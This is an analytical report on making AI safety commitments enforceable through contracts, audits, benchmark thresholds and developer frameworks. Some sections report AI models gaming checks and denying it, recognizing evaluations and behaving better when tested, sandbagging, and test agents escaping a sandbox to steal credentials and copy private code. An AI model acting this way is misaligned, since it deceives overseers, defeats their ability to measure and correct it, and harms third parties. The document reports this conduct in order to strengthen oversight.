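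Harm is closest to what the overseer cares about, and the victims often hold some of the evidence. But by the time harm occurs, it is too late to prevent it, and the overseer still has to connect it to a broken promise. *Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025) points out that a party typically can't establish a breach just by showing that it suffered a loss. It has to prove what the other side did and why that violated the contract. A developer could keep every promise and still release a model that helps someone commit a crime. A year without harm doesn't prove much either, because a catastrophic failure can be rare enough not to appear for a year.

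### How many clean trials a rare failure takes

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

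p ≈ 3/n.

At 95% confidence, 300 trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 1%. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure. A limit of 1 in 10,000 is not especially strict, since a model that performed ten million tasks a day at that rate would still fail a thousand times a day.

The developer can reasonably complain that such a test often fails models that meet the contract's requirement. A model that fails on average once in 30,000 trials is three times better than the contract requires, but it has only a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 585,000. The parties can reduce this problem by running more trials and allowing a few failures, but this costs more.

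The formula also assumes that the grader notices every failure. If it catches only half of them, the overseer needs twice as many trials. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, and AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. Every model in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat. When asked, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

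Repeating the same trial also makes n misleadingly large. An evaluator that runs 25 scenarios 1,200 times each has 30,000 runs but has learned about only 25 situations. Even if the evaluator drew those 25 at random from everything the model will face and saw no failures, the model could still fail in up to about 11% of situations.

The most serious difficulty is that the bound applies only to conditions like those of the trials. Suppose that a model recognizes a share r of its tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the remaining trials are informative, so the bound becomes

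p ≈ 3 / [(1 − r) × n].

If the model recognizes 90% of the tests (r = 90%), 30,000 clean trials rule out only failure rates above 1 in 1,000. If it recognizes every test, they rule out nothing, and more trials of the same kind don't help. The overseer can't simply correct for this, because nobody knows r with any precision.

### What a contract could rest on a cheating rate

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published figures on how often AI agents cheat by exploiting a loophole to pass a check without doing the task. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's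 Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, although it developed new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose open models did poorly on cheating.

These rates have much of what a contract term needs, because an outsider measures them, they are numbers, and they differ widely between models. A developer could promise that its next model will score below 5% when Gray Swan runs a named version of the benchmark on it. A referee could settle a dispute over this promise fairly cheaply.

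But a promise that the model "cheats less than 5% of the time" would be nearly meaningless, because the rate depends on the test. Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1% on Gray Swan's benchmark. On CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, its rate was 11%, the best result of any model, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports about 30% on a third benchmark, which is still in progress. All three figures may be correct, because the benchmarks use different scenarios.

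The number of runs matters too. One failure in 125 runs and eight failures in 1,000 both give a rate of 0.8%, but the 95% upper bound is nearly 4% for the first and about 1.4% for the second. A contract with a 5% limit should therefore state whether the limit applies to the measured rate or the upper bound.

A contract also couldn't use these rates to show that a model won't do something catastrophic. A low rate of cheating on low-stakes tasks doesn't establish that the model will behave well when the stakes are higher, though Gray Swan plausibly argues that a model that does cheat on them may have larger problems there. The developer could also game the score by training against those 25 scenarios. The rate would probably be more useful as a warning that triggers closer inspection than as proof of safety.

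### Models that recognize tests

Models have become good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed twelve models 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. It asked each model up to five yes-or-no questions about where a record came from and turned the answers into a score. A randomly chosen test record scored higher than a randomly chosen real one 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%. The newest model from each closed-source developer did best in its family.

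Li and colleagues measured only whether models can spot a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted. This matters because developers and evaluators often look for test recognition in a model's written reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites AISI's comparison of two Anthropic models. When AISI asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of cases in which the model spontaneously mentioned being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone who counted only the spontaneous remarks would have thought the problem was shrinking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the same ambiguity at OpenAI, where GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5.

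It is less settled whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. In the clearest recent case, peralice took a test environment in which Fable 5.2 was known to cheat and added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. These results come from a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

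*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of AI models controlling simulated robots, provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. This difference doesn't show that suspicion caused the better behavior, since some episodes may look both more artificial and more obviously dangerous. In one episode, the model guessed that it was in a simulation and that refusing might be the right answer, but went ahead anyway.

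Anthropic has measured how often recognizing a test affects its models' choices. It looked for signs of this recognition with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how much the choices changed, or in which direction. A contract would need that estimate, because a good score would still be worth having if awareness made models behave slightly worse.

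Some tests of AI models have already failed to give usable results. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* reports that Apollo Research, an outside safety group, could not produce meaningful results on Opus 4.6 because the model was too aware of being tested. A separate test of the model's ability to speed up AI research could no longer rule anything out after one setup produced a 427-fold speedup against a threshold of 100, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. An agreement that depended on either test would have needed a fallback.

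Models can also do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report considers that people might instruct a model to underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, or that the model might do so on its own. An overseer should worry most about human instruction, because the developer has a motive to arrange a low score. Anthropic has tried to make its tests more realistic by basing scenarios on real internal transcripts. That should lower r in the formula above, but the company acknowledges that its measures of test recognition are imperfect.

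### What outside evaluators get to see

An outside evaluator can verify only what the developer lets it examine. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a version without safeguards, and the model's unedited reasoning. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR states that it changed no conclusions because of this requirement. But it warns that OpenAI could have legally blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

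A few months earlier, METR had better terms for a study of AI agents that developers use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies shared their most capable internal models and had no right to approve the published report. However, they could redact their confidential information, and any of them could withdraw silently before approving its use. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected which redactions it contested, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

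METR's candor makes its reports more credible, but an overseer should not base a contract on an evaluator whose access depends on the developer's goodwill. The overseer can use its leverage to get the evaluator a right of access for a fixed period, a right to publish conclusions, and payment that the developer can't withdraw. Developers may resist. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, maintains in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments can complement but not replace internal safety processes.

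Brundage (of the auditing institute AVERI) and colleagues propose a more formal system with four "AI Assurance Levels." Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system through an interface, plus some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documentation | Any intentional concealment |
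| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training logs, computing records, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
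| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 the peak of existing practice. They thought level 2 could be ready by mid-2026, level 3 possibly by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if companies and funders invested soon. They recommended level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

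Audits at levels 1 and 2 assume that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor, but a contract with large penalties gives it a reason to. The overseer who most needs an audit would therefore want level 3, which was not yet available when Brundage and colleagues wrote. They recommend that auditors draw an adverse conclusion if a company refuses access without an adequate reason. A contract could adopt the same rule in the meantime, since a refusal is much easier to prove than whatever the company was hiding.

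Auditors can also draw the wrong conclusion about a company from accurate findings about what they examined. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit may approve a well-controlled public product while a riskier model runs internally, and that the developer may add a tool or loosen a filter after the audit ends. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi points to a real case in which METR had tested an early version of a model that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released. Testing the stronger version would tend to overstate the risk, but the next mismatch might understate it. At level 2, auditors would check that the model they tested is the one the company deploys.

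### Paying to make a fact provable

In Corrao and colleagues' model, the parties design and pay for the ability to prove a breach. One party promises an action, and whatever it actually does leaves evidence. The other party can prove a breach only with evidence that the promised action could not have produced. Without such evidence, the arbitrator assumes that the promise was kept.

Suppose a developer gives its safety team two weeks for tests that need six. The final report might look the same either way, so it can't prove that testing was cut short. If an outside server records the time of each test run, a log that covers only fourteen days would prove that the developer broke a promise to test for six weeks. People inside the company know how long testing lasted with or without the server, but the log lets outsiders verify it, though it can't show whether the team was careful.

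This evidence has two kinds of cost, a distinction Corrao and colleagues take from legal scholarship. The parties pay front-end costs, such as those of foreseeing situations and drafting terms, whether or not a dispute arises. They pay back-end costs later, when they have to gather and present proof. Corrao and colleagues find that even small front-end costs make it best to distinguish only a limited number of actions, but back-end costs alone do not, even when they are large.

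*Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?* (Rinehart, 2025) explains the reason using a contract with ten grades of performance. Splitting "good" into "good" and "slightly better than good" requires rules to separate the new grade from its neighbors, and the number of distinctions grows roughly with the square of the number of grades. The benefit is tiny because few cases fall between the two. Back-end costs differ because the parties pay only for events that actually happen, and the terms they choose affect which events happen.

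For a safety agreement, this favors a few clear steps over a finely graded scale. The steps might be no outside testing, an agreed minimum and the full set of tests. High stakes don't necessarily justify more steps, since Corrao and colleagues find that high-value and low-value contracts can be equally coarse. The stakes do affect how much it is worth spending to prevent gaming of a test, so expensive auditing is easier to justify for catastrophic risks than for mild ones. In the worked example with invented numbers, raising the harm from 200 to 2,000 made a sound test's advantage over a gamed one 16 times as large.

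In the theory, the party that wants proof can design the evidence, but an AI developer owns the servers, writes the logs and employs the witnesses. The overseer therefore has to negotiate outside logging and access before closing, along with its other terms. Some of the tools are also immature. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial by Anthropic and AISI of a protected computing environment in which neither the auditor nor the company has to reveal its secrets, but so far the trial has covered only small systems that are not in commercial use.

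Good records may also fail to persuade a court. Rinehart doubts that data logs or model weights would satisfy legal standards of proof. The legal scholars Robert Scott and George Triantis share Bolton's doubts about how economists treat verifiability, and they want contract theory to account for how litigation works. The parties can reduce this problem by agreeing on a referee with technical training and deciding in advance which logs the referee will accept and who pays for the analysis. A court then has to decide only whether they followed the procedure.

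The table applies the four questions to matters a safety overseer is likely to raise. The marks describe what was practical in late 2026, and several would change if level 3 audits became available.

| Safety matter | What would settle a dispute | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The developer spent an agreed sum on safety work | Accounts and payroll, with a definition of safety work | Specify |
| An outside evaluator got the agreed access on time | Access records and correspondence | Specify |
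| The developer delivered a safety report by a set date | The report itself | Specify |
| Safety teams received an agreed share of computing power | Computing records that an auditor has checked | Specify with a referee |
| The developer ran the agreed tests on the model it released | Outside logs and a check that the two models match | Specify with a referee |
| The model scored below a limit on a named benchmark | An outside run with agreed rules on cheating | Specify with a referee |
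| The model fails less than once in 10,000 trials on an agreed set of tasks | About 30,000 varied trials without a failure | Specify with a referee |
| The developer promptly reported the serious incidents it knew about | Monitoring logs, staff interviews and whistleblowers | Specify with a referee |
| A breach of the agreement caused a particular harm | Expert evidence on conduct and cause, after the event | Specify with a referee |
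| The model behaves as well in real use as in tests | No accepted method | Leave to judgment |
| A capability nobody anticipated is too dangerous to release | Expert opinion, probably divided | Leave to judgment |
| Managers took the safety team's warnings seriously | Minutes and interviews, open to several readings | Leave to judgment |

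## Writing safety outcomes into an agreement

Once an overseer knows which facts it can prove, it can start drafting. An outcome term has to specify what the parties measure, when the term applies, which result triggers it, who decides whether that result has occurred, what happens then, and how the term can be changed. A weakness in any one of these parts can give the developer a way out.

In this clause on cyberattacks, all of them are weak:

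> The Developer will not publicly release a model if it determines, under its safety policy at the time, that the model poses an unacceptable risk of enabling serious cyberattacks. If it breaches this clause, it will take appropriate corrective action.

A stronger version might read as follows, with the capitalized terms defined elsewhere in the agreement:

> (1) From the start of training, the Developer will run each Covered Model only inside the Secure Environment until the Evaluator certifies that the model has passed version 3 of the Test. (2) A model passes if the upper 95% confidence bound on its success rate is below 20%. Attempts that exploit a fault in the Test count as successes. If the Test is not finished, the model fails. (3) A model that fails stays in the Secure Environment until the Panel finds that the safeguards in Schedule B work. Each party chooses one member of the Panel,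 and those two choose the third. (4) If the Developer breaches this clause, the Overseer may withhold every unpaid installment until the Evaluator confirms that the breach has ended. (5) Passing the Test does not oblige anyone to approve a release. (6) Any change to this clause, the Test or the Schedules needs the Overseer's written consent. If the Evaluator finds that the Test no longer measures the danger, no new model passes until the parties agree on a replacement or the Panel chooses one.

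A referee can check a success rate on a named test but not a term like "unacceptable risk," although the success rate covers less. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and the companies' thresholds often rest on words like "severe" or "acceptable." A stronger clause also specifies how to count cheating, because that choice made METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol so hard to interpret.

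Named tests go out of date, so the last paragraph of the clause provides for replacing them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 newer flaws. If a contract had named only ExploitBench, the developer could have argued that the perfect score proved nothing.

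Under the weak clause, the developer judges itself, as often happens in real policies. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, with oversight from a board committee. Under the stronger clause, an outside evaluator determines the score. A panel decides whether the safeguards work, because that question requires judgment however carefully the parties write Schedule B.

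A memo could satisfy a clause that requires only "appropriate corrective action". A stronger clause lets the overseer withhold money it hasn't yet paid, without having to sue first. Confining a model to the Secure Environment also penalizes the developer, which earns nothing from the model while it is confined and so has a reason to get the safeguards working quickly.

### Danger before release

The weak clause applies only to public release, but a developer may run a model for months before releasing it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by two advocacy groups, about 1,200 agents that should have been separate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took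 part in the attack, which included stealing credentials and copying private code.

OpenAI had warnings. On June 27, its staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that it did not need to be stopped. After agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company patched the server and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own models were behind the attack on Hugging Face. A clause triggered by public release would not have applied at any point during these events.

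In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that internal development and testing become riskier as models improve. OpenAI's earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. The company paused one kind of training for two weeks and extended the monitoring, which it estimated would take about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It also adopted a rule that would suit a contract well. When the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. An auditor could check compliance from the logs.

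The stronger clause would have covered these models from the start of training, but it would have prevented the attack only if the Secure Environment had contained them. OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox. The overseer therefore needs the agreement to require outside testing of the environment as well as the model, and reporting of escapes even when they cause no harm.

### Where better drafting stops helping

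Suppose the overseer gets every word of the stronger clause. Three results from economics suggest what could still go wrong.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied workers with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect students' curiosity and clear thinking. Paying more for the measured task makes the others relatively less attractive, so if the unmeasured work is essential, the employer may do best to offer no bonus, even for tasks it can measure accurately.

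For a simple version with invented numbers, suppose a developer has 40 safety researchers. It assigns m of them to tests named in a contract and u to looking for dangers nobody has named. Both kinds of work are essential, so let the value of the whole effort be

√(m × u).

An even split gives √(20 × 20) = 20. If a large penalty depends on the named tests, the developer may assign 36 people to them and 4 to everything else, which gives √(36 × 4) = 12. The contracted scores improve, but the value of the safety work falls by 40%.

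Anthropic has reported something like this. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company extended the maximum interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the policy's 2026 revision also defended dropping requirements that "were distorting our safety efforts." A company that wants looser rules has a motive to make such complaints, but the one about frequent testing is specific and fits the theory.

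Holmström and Milgrom's remedy is to put tasks that are easy to measure in one job and tasks that are hard to measure in another. An overseer could require a separate team for open-ended research, with a guaranteed budget that doesn't depend on any score.

Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston (1998) conclude in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity* that when some conduct is unverifiable, the parties may do better to leave verifiable conduct out of the contract as well, because one side's freedom to act may be the only thing that deters the other side from cheating.

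Suppose a donor wants a developer to be candid about its safety problems. Both sides can tell whether the developer is candid, but a court could not. Hiding problems saves the developer $4 million. The donor could promise $10 million for next year, which is easy to verify, or leave the amount open. If the amount is open, the donor would give $10 million to a candid developer and $5 million to one it distrusts. The developer would then lose $5 million in funding by hiding problems, more than the $4 million it saves, so it is candid. With the fixed promise, it would keep the full grant and gain $4 million by hiding them. The less complete contract therefore works better, provided the donor would actually cut the grant and the developer would miss the money. Open Philanthropy also left the renewal of its 2017 grant open, but OpenAI soon didn't need the money.

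This is the reason for the fifth paragraph of the stronger clause. If passing the test entitled the developer to release its model, the overseer could no longer act on something worrying that it had seen but couldn't prove. The test score should be a minimum requirement, and the overseer should keep discretion over the release of a model that meets it.

Steven Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed why penalties weaken when the harm exceeds what the responsible party owns. A firm can't lose more than its assets, so it treats every larger harm as if it were only that large. If a precaution costs c and reduces the probability of harm by Δp, a firm with assets A that faces liability for harm H will take the precaution only when

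c < Δp × min(H, A).

Say a developer could spend $300 million to cut the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The spending would reduce the expected harm by $10 billion, so it is clearly worth doing. But a developer with $20 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so the spending would reduce its expected liability by only $200 million, and the developer keeps the $300 million instead.

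OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Not For Private Gain puts the OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company at close to $200 billion. A promise to pay damages after a disaster on that scale would deter OpenAI less than it should and would hardly deter a smaller developer. Compulsory insurance would help with moderate harms. For the largest ones, the contract has to impose consequences earlier, when a test fails or a safeguard is missing and the developer still has something to lose.

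### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

For several years, the best-known AI contract term tied to an outcome concerned money rather than safety. It made Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend on whether OpenAI had built AGI, and the two companies repeatedly changed how that would be determined.

| Version | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
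| From 2019 | Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Microsoft's license, which covered only technology from before AGI |
| 2023 addition, according to press reports | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors | OpenAI's board, reportedly with Microsoft's agreement | Microsoft's access to later technology |
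| October 2025 | OpenAI's declaration, without a published test | An independent expert panel, which had to verify the declaration | OpenAI's revenue-share payments, and Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods until 2030 at the latest |
| April 2026 | Nothing, as far as the payments are concerned | The calendar | Revenue-share payments now run through 2030 whatever the technology does, up to a cap |

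The first version left the decision to a board that controlled the company, and the company stood to gain from it. Microsoft apparently thought AGI was a distant prospect at the time. Nobody had agreed on a list of work for measuring "most economically valuable work", or on how to compare people with machines.

The profit figure was easier for an accountant to check, but it had little to do with AGI. A company might earn $100 billion from a popular chatbot without building AGI, or build AGI and earn nothing for years. The accounts alone couldn't settle the test either, because it reportedly depended on how much the systems were capable of earning.

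The expert panel addressed bias in the decision but left the standard vague. The companies did not publish the panel's members or a test for it to apply. They also reduced what its decision could affect by extending Microsoft's license to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Six months later, they stopped the revenue share from depending on the panel's decision too. The two companies, which had excellent lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, had moved from relying on one party's judgment to using a number, then a panel, and finally a date.

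A safety overseer can't copy them completely, because reaching a date, such as January 1, 2031, doesn't make a model safe. But a date makes a good fallback. For example, a restriction could last until a panel finds that the safeguards work, with an outside review every six months if the panel can't agree. The history also suggests that an overseer should settle the definition before the result matters, since by 2025 both companies knew roughly what each would lose from an early declaration of AGI.

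### What target-based finance has achieved

A sustainability-linked bond is a loan whose interest rate depends on whether the borrower meets an environmental or social target. Unlike a green bond, it lets the borrower spend the money on anything. Enel, the Italian energy company, issued the first in 2019. The usual penalty for missing the target is a step-up, an increase in the interest rate of perhaps a quarter of a percentage point.

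Several of Enel's bonds required it to reduce its direct emissions to 148 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour by the end of 2023. Enel reported 160 grams and blamed the energy crisis, during which Italy's government had called for coal plants to produce more. The interest rate on roughly €10 billion of bonds still rose by a quarter of a point. Bondholders didn't have to show that Enel had been careless or that its emissions had harmed them, because the contract specified a number, a date and an automatic rate increase.

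But the penalty was small. A quarter of a percentage point on €10 billion is about €25 million a year, or around 0.4% of Enel's 2023 ordinary net income of about €6.5 billion. Enel cut its emissions per kilowatt-hour by about 30% that year, from 229 grams, but it seems unlikely to have done so mainly to avoid the penalty. The bonds are better evidence that a simple outcome term can operate without a lawsuit than that such terms change what companies do.

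Borrowers have also found ways to make missing a target cheaper. In *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, Imtiaz Ul Haq and Djeneba Doumbia (2022) pointed to late target dates and rights to repay the bond early. If a ten-year bond has a target date in year eight, a quarter-point step-up applies for only two years and costs the borrower 0.5% of the principal in total. If investors accepted an interest rate 0.1 points lower because the bond had a target, the borrower saves 1% of the principal over the ten years, so it comes out ahead even if it misses the target.

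An AI developer could profit from a safety clause in the same way, by accepting a mild penalty in return for a respected funder's endorsement. To check for this, the overseer can estimate what the developer gains from signing, what it saves by missing the target, and what it would pay in penalties. The penalty also has to come early, because developers replace AI models within months and a target date in year eight would be of little use.

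### Promises that developers write for themselves

The most detailed outcome terms in AI are in the safety frameworks that developers publish. These frameworks describe dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one calls for, so they read rather like contracts. But the developer usually writes, interprets and amends its framework alone.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives these documents some legal weight. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, and must then follow it. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. The state didn't have to design tests for a technology that changes every few months, but each developer chooses the standard the state will hold it to. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, called this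 a low floor.

The first prominent dispute, reported by Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026. It was OpenAI's first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released it without the required safeguards against misalignment, which would guard against the model itself acting deceptively or sabotaging work.

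The disagreement is about one row of a table in the framework. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment at the High level for "large-scale internal deployment." A neighboring column, which explains the risk, contains a sentence that begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability." OpenAI read that sentence as a condition on the requirement. It judged that the model couldn't operate independently for long periods, so it considered the extra safeguards unnecessary. It based that judgment on indirect tests and the views of internal experts, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy.

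The Midas Project seems to have the better reading, because the requirement contains no condition about autonomy. But OpenAI had some basis for its argument. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had used the word "probably" in summarizing this requirement. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous and published its interpretation in the safety report that accompanied the model. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Under a contract with a referee, OpenAI would have needed a ruling before the release. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is about 0.0003% of OpenAI's 2025 valuation of $300 billion.

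In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. The table compares the framework with the older policy.

| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion |
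| Models inside the company | Covers significant internal agents, and requires safeguards during development at the "Critical" level | Mainly covers models deployed externally; covers internal ones in some cases, for risks from evading oversight |
| At the highest capability level | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI does not deploy while the remaining risk is unacceptable; no express duty to halt development |
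| Outside testers | OpenAI uses them if it thinks the case warrants it and they are available | OpenAI may seek their input |
| Final decision | OpenAI's leadership, with oversight from a board committee | Refers to the older policy |

Not For Private Gain calls the new document a watered-down version of the old one. This criticism is fair about internal models and the duty to halt, but less convincing about outside testers, where the older policy already left OpenAI much discretion. The new framework is broader in some respects, since it covers much smaller harms and includes harmful manipulation. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach. But the company has named the newer document as its framework under SB 53, so California can probably no longer directly enforce the Preparedness Framework's promise to halt development.

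OpenAI soon had to apply that promise. On August 7 it determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The Preparedness Framework had set no safeguards for that level because OpenAI had expected to update the document first but had not done so. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI held back its largest training run until August 28. On September 1 it said that Astra was at the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later.

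The delays were costly, so the framework seems to have had some influence on OpenAI. The company also had evidence that the safeguards had improved. When tested with requests for prohibited help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the framework set no minimum figure, so no outsider could say that a rate of 91.5% broke OpenAI's promise. OpenAI chose the tests, judged the results and decided to resume.

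Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. The February 2026 revision removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals that are "not hard commitments," along with regular risk reports. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections.

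Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. It now promises to delay in two situations: when it is clearly ahead in developing a highly capable model, and when it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors have strong protections, in which case it will match those protections. OpenAI's framework has a related exception that allows weaker safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, as long as OpenAI publicly says it is making this change and remains more protective than the rival.

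*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, and some decided that no developer's safety promises were worth much. Anthropic's argument about competition is a serious one, because a pause by one company may achieve little. But Anthropic could have foreseen competition when it made the original promise in 2023. Anthropic decided for itself that it needed an exception, whereas a contract could have included one for reckless rivals and let a referee decide whether it applied.

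A developer can frequently change terms it wrote itself. According to the change log, Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026 and twice revised its threshold for AI that automates AI research, which it said had "proven difficult to operationalize." Some changes strengthened outside scrutiny. In April, for example, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request external reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. But the board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy, and the annual outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

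One of the roadmap's goals is close to an outcome term. Anthropic set out to build an internal system at least as good at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards as all the participants in its public bug bounty program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished in October, ahead of its target of January 1, 2027, after comparing the system with the program's results from April to September. Because the goal already has a measure, a comparison and a date, an overseer would only need to add an outside judge and a consequence for missing it.

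An overseer can use a developer's framework as a first draft. The agreement should attach a dated copy and require the developer to follow that copy even if it later publishes a weaker one. It should also cover the whole framework, not just the part written for regulators. Anthropic has a separate compliance document, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports the lawyer Nathan Calvin's objection that this document contains no binding provisions on internal deployment.

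### Government goals and private inspectors

If a developer can't bind itself to safety outcomes while its rivals are free, one solution is to bind every developer. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a way to do this. A government sets the outcomes it wants, licenses private regulators to achieve them, and revokes the license of any regulator whose clients fall short. Developers must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. For example, a government might set a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars and let the regulators compete to find the cheapest reliable way of meeting it.

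This division of labor addresses a weakness of government, which rarely has enough technical staff to write detailed rules for AI and can't revise them every few months. Private regulators can pay for expertise, and they have a reason to invent better tests. But Hadfield and Freedman stress in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that private governance can't do everything government can.

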